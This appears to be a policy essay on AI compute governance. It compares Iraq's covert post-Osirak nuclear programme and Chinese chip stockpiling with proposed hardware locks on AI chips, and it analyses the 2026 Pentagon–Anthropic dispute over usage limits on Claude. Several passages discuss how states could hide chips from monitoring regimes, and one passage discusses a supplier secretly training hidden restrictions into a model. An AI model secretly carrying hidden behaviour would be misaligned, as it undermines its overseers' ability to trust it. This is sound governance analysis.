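In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned two years earlier. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter the Israelis and should build it in secret. The new programme had its own organisation and staff, ample funding and a clear mandate, according to a passage by Braut-Hegghammer quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2011).

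Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. After the 1991 Gulf War, Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, similarly estimated that Iraq had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, with equipment and labour worth $5 billion to $10 billion over a decade. Because these figures cover the whole decade, they don't show how much of the growth came soon after the raid.

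Without a reactor, Jafar's scientists could not make plutonium, so they turned to enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the form that can explode. The Arms Control Association notes that they had been evaluating enrichment before the raid, but that Iraq later declared it had decided to pursue it afterwards. The scientists tried several techniques at once. One used large electromagnets to separate the two forms of uranium by weight. Another, which they worked on from 1982 until they gave it up in mid-1987, forced uranium gas through barriers.

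Iraq hid its weapons programme partly by staying in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after Jafar persuaded Saddam that leaving would reveal their intentions. International inspectors could keep visiting the ruins of Osirak and confirming that the reactor no longer worked, while the real programme went ahead elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter their plants, mask the heat from them, and build outer walls that would blow away in an attack and leave the structure standing. The concealment was imperfect, because part of the electromagnetic work took place at Tuwaitha, the site of the bombed reactor. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes the staff there as uneasy about the 1981 bombing.

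Iraq also tried to depend less on foreign suppliers. CNAS's *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012) points out that the new programme was meant to develop local technology and expertise, which would leave those suppliers with less to withhold.

Iraq's nuclear weapons program made little progress for several years despite its funding. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. They blamed an agency run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them. The work began to speed up only after Kamil ignored a rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment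 from Germany and other countries.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and secret plans for a thousand. Jafar expected enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Davis and Kay thought the electromagnetic plant alone had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from that amount. Iraq also needed a working bomb design, and Reiter lists several problems that the designers had not fully solved by 1991, including the explosive lenses that would compress the core. The Washington Institute says inspectors lacked documents showing how far the work had got. Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

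The invasion also led Iraq to plan something close to a seizure. Iraq still held several kilograms of highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel, which international inspectors checked. According to the Middle East Policy Council's article, Iraq's crash programme after the invasion included a plan to divert this uranium after the November 1990 inspection. The hidden programme's scientists and workshops made the plan conceivable, since a government with only the fuel would have had little use for it.

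### Did the raid buy time?

Ten weeks after the raid, a US State Department assessment described a temporary setback that might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the setback significant but said that Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed.

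Defenders of the Osirak raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it went to war with an American-led coalition in 1991. Reiter sets out Jeremy Tamsett's argument that losing the reactor forced Iraq into enrichment, which it never mastered. Major Peter Ford, an American fighter pilot who interviewed Israeli policymakers, claims more modestly that such strikes can at best give other measures time to work. Reiter replies that Osirak would not have produced a bomb by 1991 anyway, because France would have cut off the fuel and the designers would have faced the same unsolved problems.

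Braut-Hegghammer finds that the 1981 raid pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also gave it a reason to follow that route to the end. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, summarise the finding that secrecy itself slowed the work. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done without it. If he would have let the old effort drift, the raid delayed nothing. But Iraq was already at war with Iran, and that war might have led him to organise a serious programme anyway, on the easier route.

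The delay proved useful in the end because Iraq invaded Kuwait, which no one in Israel could have counted on in 1981. Without the invasion, the raid would have left Iraq with a larger programme that foreigners could neither monitor nor cut off from fuel, in place of a reactor where they could do both.

A lock on chips should create a weaker motive to hide than Israel's June 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor did. A lock kills nobody and leaves the host with working machines, which it could lose if the other keyholders catch it cheating. After the raid, Iraq had no reactor left for France to threaten. Braut-Hegghammer also cautions against predicting the effect of other strikes from this one. But a lock gives a state more opportunity to hide chips if the state hears about it beforehand, because it can start buying them the same day. Iraq could hide nothing in advance because Israel gave no warning.

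### Buying before the rules change

On 7 October 2022 the US government began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that fell below the limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of these chips, $1 billion for delivery that year and the rest for 2024, partly because they feared tighter rules. The US government extended the controls to the weaker chips that October, before the 2024 deliveries could begin, so the companies had acted too late to get most of what they wanted.

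Buyers of chipmaking machines had more time. In June 2023, the Dutch government published new licensing rules for ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. The rules took effect in September, but ASML could keep shipping many of the affected machines until the end of the year. China accounted for 14% of ASML's machine sales in 2022, 29% in 2023 and 49% in the first three months of 2024.

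Stockpiling accounts for only part of that rise. ASML attributed much of the 2023 increase to a backlog, having earlier been able to fill less than half of its Chinese orders, and many of the machines went to factories making older kinds of chip that the rules did not cover. The orders for AI chips also reflected ordinary demand, since large internet companies around the world were trying to buy them in 2023. Fear of the rules probably affected the timing of Chinese companies' purchases more than their decision to buy.

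On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, without advance notice, that the company now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the previous limits. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not ship a further $2.5 billion, so the rule stopped about a third of what would otherwise have been delivered in those three months. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and components it could no longer use.

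### Smuggling and home production

Smuggled chips may leave no invoices or customs records, unlike legal purchases made in a hurry. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. The range is wide mainly because so little is known. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number needed to train a leading model at 10,000 to 100,000. The middle figure exceeds that, but smugglers sell to whoever pays, so a government would have to find the chips and gather them in one place before it could train such a model.

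The controls caused the smuggling, though not the demand for chips, because buyers have no reason to smuggle what they can buy openly. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought many more chips, and records would exist for nearly all of them. Controls can therefore reduce the total number of chips in a country while increasing the number that nobody can trace, and the number of untraceable chips matters more than the total for a later lock.

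Domestic production is harder to attribute to the 2022 controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan aimed for much greater self-sufficiency. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, about 204 billion in its second in 2019, and 344 billion in its third in 2024. Growth at the earlier rate would have brought the third round to about 300 billion, so by this very rough measure most of that round's money would have come without the controls. The 2019 round may itself have been partly a response to earlier American measures against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei.

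The controls more clearly increased demand for Chinese chips than prompted plans to make them, since companies that had preferred Nvidia's chips now had to consider Huawei's. Output was still small in the middle of 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of Huawei's supply came from abroad. CSIS reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million of the processors in Huawei's AI chips for intermediaries that concealed the buyer. This stockpile was enough for Huawei to keep assembling chips after that supply ended.

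China had a chip industry and a budget for it well before 2022, whereas Saddam had no organisation behind his ambition until the 1981 raid. Outside pressure may therefore have sped up China's programme, but it did not create it. The result for a lock is still similar, because foreign keyholders can require their keys in the chips they export but not in chips designed and made in China, unless Beijing agrees.

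### Stockpiling before a ban

So far the buyers have mostly been companies that wanted to stay in business. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, warns that governments might also stockpile compute, to keep some AI capability that nobody monitors. He considers an agreement that would ban AI training above a certain size, gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory. States that expected such an agreement might build up stockpiles beforehand, he writes, and might also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors.

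Barnett's point is a warning, and he cites no state that has done this. The record since 2022 still makes it believable. If companies order billions of dollars of chips because of rumours about export rules, a government that feared for its security would have a stronger reason to buy chips and more money to do it. Barnett is somewhat less worried about chips in secret state facilities than about chips scattered among many owners, which he thinks might be impossible to recover. A government could still bring its own stock back under control if it had the political will.

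A hidden stock of chips can also become more useful over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a state hides a tenth of the chips it would need today to train a dangerous model. The stock would become large enough after about two years at the slowest of these rates, or about seven months at the fastest. Restrictions on research would slow this down, and Barnett thinks any ban lasting more than a few months would need them. But the state could still use any improvements published before the ban on its hidden chips.

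It may already be possible to hide many AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which researchers traced 15.7 million to particular companies. They attribute another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small firms and some unknown. Most of these owners presumably have nothing to conceal, but an anxious government could not tell a gap in the records from a secret stockpile.

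### How hidden chips change a later seizure

Suppose a host state seizes its locked data centres, needs 90 days to break the locks, and then needs 30 days of those chips' full output to complete a decisive project. If it also has hidden chips, it can use them to work on the project during the 90 days.

| Hidden chips, as a share of the locked ones | Days from seizure to completion |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
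| 10% | 109 |
| 20% | 100 |
| One third | 90 |
| One half | 60 |

A small hidden stock shortens the delay only slightly. If the hidden chips amount to more than a third of the locked ones, the host can finish the project before the locks break and has no need to seize the locked chips. A host willing to wait 300 days could finish it in secret, also without a seizure, with a hidden stock one tenth the size of the locked one. These figures assume that the work runs as well on a small group of chips as on a large one, which is not true of every training run. They are more realistic for a host that wants to use a model it already has, because a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

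In the worked example, a secret stock of chips removed the host's reason to seize early. This does not reassure its rivals, who cannot see the stock or be sure that it is small. Suppose they think there is a one-in-four chance that the host has hidden half as many chips as it has declared. If they plan to respond within 120 days of a seizure, they accept a 25% risk of being too late. To avoid that risk, they have to act within 60 days, even though the host is probably telling the truth. The lock still delays the host by 90 days, but the host's rivals can safely use only part of that time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the same visibility problem for threats of sabotage between AI rivals.

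Iraq shows that such suspicion can lead to war even after the hidden programme has ended. In 1991 inspectors uncovered a nuclear programme much larger than they had imagined, which Iraq had hidden without being attacked for it. After that, many governments were slow to believe Iraqi denials. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely because its leaders believed that Saddam was again hiding forbidden weapons. The American search team found no stockpiles. Its final report, which Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes on the effects of the 1981 raid, concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

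A state wrongly suspected of hiding capacity may want a hidden reserve in case others attack it or cut it off, and building one would make the suspicion true. The consultants behind the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy had feared this.

### Lowering the motive to hide

A state will hide chips as insurance if it thinks a cut-off is likely enough. Suppose a hidden stock costs 5 to buy and conceal, and is worth 40 if the other keyholders turn off the declared chips. The state gains by hiding it when it puts the chance of a cut-off above 5/40, or 12.5%. If the state also has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and would then lose legal access worth 50, its expected cost rises from 5 to 15 and the threshold rises to 37.5%.

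Short notice leaves less time to buy. The H20 rule cut off deliveries overnight, whereas the Dutch rules left half a year. But one government can surprise a company more easily than a group of governments can surprise one of its members, because the host would normally help negotiate a lock and its legislature might have to approve it. Short notice also doesn't prevent buying in anticipation of a rule. Chinese companies placed their orders in 2023 before Washington had announced anything.

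An inventory of chips is more useful if governments complete it before they announce a lock. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, most existing chips enter the system through declarations that states make when they join an agreement, so a state has the whole negotiation to decide what to leave out. Barnett would have governments start now, by identifying stockpiles at home and abroad and requiring the next generation of chips to report their location in order to work. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them remote use of chips in large data centres instead. Governments could justify most of this as ordinary export enforcement, so it need not reveal that a lock is coming. With a reliable count from before the announcement, they would at least notice if chips later disappeared. An honest state would also benefit, because it could show that its chips still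 matched the count.

The 37.5% threshold depends on legal access being worth having. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes access to advanced chips the main reward for joining an agreement, and only states that accept the agreement's safeguards could import them. Barnett's scheme would let states keep running existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous, so hospitals and businesses would lose little. This access gives the host more to lose if it is caught. If the host believes the access will last, it will also see less chance of the cut-off it is insuring against.

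It is hard to convince a host country that its access to chips will last. In the summer of 2025 the US government agreed to license the H20 again, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Their possible reasons included a wish to help Huawei and the risk that a supplier that had suddenly cut off sales once could do so again. A promise of access would be more credible if no supplier could withdraw access during a dispute, as under the baseline ruleset that Aarne and Petrie suggest for flexHEG chips. The keyholders would give up some of their leverage over the host, but the host would have less reason to keep a secret second set of chips.

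## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon came to distrust Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, without having suffered the kind of cutoff that gave Chinese officials reason to distrust a chip supplier. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks a target without a human decision. The government responded by excluding the company from military contracts and trying to cut it off from much of its other business.

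The dispute shows how a state reacted when it thought a private company might refuse to let it use AI in a war. But Anthropic's terms banned two uses outright, whereas a delay safeguard would have slowed them down, and the government took no chips or model.

### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded the two disputed uses.

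In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include a similar clause.

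On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the military or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This second threat was the closest the government came to a seizure. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

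On the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop, and threatened criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

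Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, sent him revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close here", but the two sides never signed.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both.

| | Trial court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
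|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement law of 2010 | Federal supply-chain law of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She read the 2010 law as aimed at covert sabotage, not at companies that openly insist on contract terms. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

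Lin's ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend that designation because it was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

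On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

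### Why influence over a model can count as a risk

The appeals majority started from Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would work as intended when needed. On this argument, a supplier that means no harm can still be a security risk, because its power to shape the model is enough to make the model unreliable for the state.

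The government's supporters make the same point about command. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

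Much of the evidence in California suggests that Anthropic had less power than the Pentagon feared. In a memo that was the only analysis behind the designation, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But once a model is running on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, see what users ask, or enforce its usage policy by technical means. By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim about remote interference.

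The refusals its lawyers cited in California came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using instead of the government version. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Anthropic could still train a hidden restriction into a future model before delivering it. The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it, but no test covers every situation. Two of the appeals judges stressed at the May hearing that such models are unpredictable. Lin answered that the same is true of any AI supplier, so only the government's loss of trust set Anthropic apart. The majority thought a company's declared wish to restrict its model was a good enough reason to trust it less.

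In the earlier worked example, a leader who overestimates the strength of a lock is more likely to seize early. Michael's memo is a real case of such an overestimate, if he believed what he wrote. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected him if the government had shown it the memo first. Foreign governments that held off switches for a locked data centre could not offer the same reassurance, because they would have the power that Michael wrongly attributed to Anthropic.

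### Limits on things the Pentagon said it did not want

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's limits did not block anything the Pentagon intended to do. NATO's coded locks likewise did not hinder a host country that had no intention of using the weapons without authorization, and they provoked no known seizure.

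The reaction may have differed partly because everyone knew what NATO's locks blocked, whereas somebody has to decide whether a particular operation counts as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would be waiting for a company's permission. In his 27 February post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Amodei had written the day before that the company had never tried to limit its technology case by case, and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon.

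A limit that covers only forbidden acts can therefore still alarm a state if an outsider decides what the limit means. This is a reason to prefer rules for locked chips that a machine can apply, such as a cap on the size of a training run, over rules that require a keyholder to judge the purpose of the work.

### Fear of refusal or punishment for criticism

The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Amodei had called for AI safety measures for years without being punished, and the government acted only after he rejected the contract term. It also kept negotiating after he criticised it publicly, and said it would not have done so if his speech were the problem.

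Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the disputed limits were in place, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press as one reason the risk had grown. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. Lin also thought that if officials considered Anthropic a saboteur, it made little sense to threaten to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the military.

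That threat does make sense if officials feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude. A government has the most to lose when a supplier can withhold a tool it finds essential, and compelling the supplier would remove that danger. Michael's message the day after the designation also fits this explanation, because signing the "all lawful uses" clause would have settled who decides how Claude is used. But the government later told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, this was another commitment problem. No promise from Anthropic could have ended the dispute, and it is hard to see why Hegseth had demanded one.

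The breadth of the government's response is harder to explain by fear of refusal in wartime. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no military role, also stopped using Claude. The order to contractors covered business unrelated to the military, and the government conceded that no law authorised it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account by the law firm Wiley, reports that the government's lawyers also said the designation under the 2010 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. A government worried about sabotage would probably have restricted that use first.

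Fear of refusal therefore plausibly explains the ultimatum and the removal of Claude from military systems, while retaliation better explains the boycott and the ban on civilian agencies. The two motives can also work together, since publicly punishing one supplier warns others not to ask for similar limits. The dispute only modestly supports the claim that outside control provokes states, because Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented, and the Pentagon had operated under the same limits for two years.

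### Switching suppliers or forcing one to comply

A state that dislikes a supplier's limits can tolerate them, switch to another supplier or compel the current one to drop them. Suppose that a refusal at a critical moment would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the chance of such a refusal is 2% in peacetime and 5% in war. The expected harm from tolerating the limits is then 20 units in peacetime and 50 in war. Suppose also that compelling the supplier would do 30 units of harm through lawsuits and lost cooperation, and that switching would do 10 if a rival product is ready and 60 if not.

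| | Tolerate | Switch | Compel | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, rival ready | 20 | 10 | 30 | Switch |
| Peace, no rival ready | 20 | 60 | 30 | Tolerate |
| War, rival ready | 50 | 10 | 30 | Switch |
| War, no rival ready | 50 | 60 | 30 | Compel |

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's deal showed that at least one was willing. This may be why the government never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic. A host state whose main data centres have foreign-controlled locks would find it much harder to switch, as China's slow replacement of American chips suggests. It might put up with the locks for years and then use force in a crisis.

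The government could threaten Anthropic much faster than it could replace Claude. It went from ultimatum to formal designation in a week, and some civilian agencies blocked Claude within hours. But in early March the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Until they did, it depended on a company it had just declared a danger, and Trump's threat of criminal consequences was meant to keep Anthropic helpful. During those months the Pentagon was closer to the bottom row of the table, already in a conflict but without a fully installed replacement.

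The Pentagon also made its demand while planning to deploy Claude more widely. Each system built around a model makes that model harder to replace, so a government that expects to rely more heavily on a supplier has a reason to fight over the terms early. The court records do not show that officials reasoned this way, but if they did, this was a commercial form of the preventive motive.

Switching suppliers does not always end the government's dependence on the old one. In April, a few weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered for defending computer networks. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already using the model. The government may return to a supplier whose product rivals can't match, and then face the same argument over limits.

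Amodei's offer to help with a handover made switching easier, and so gave the government less reason to use compulsion. Foreign keyholders could similarly promise that a host's chips would keep running for 180 days after any decision to switch them off. That would give an honest host time to find other computing power, but it would also let a host planning a seizure keep full use of the chips while it tried to break the lock.
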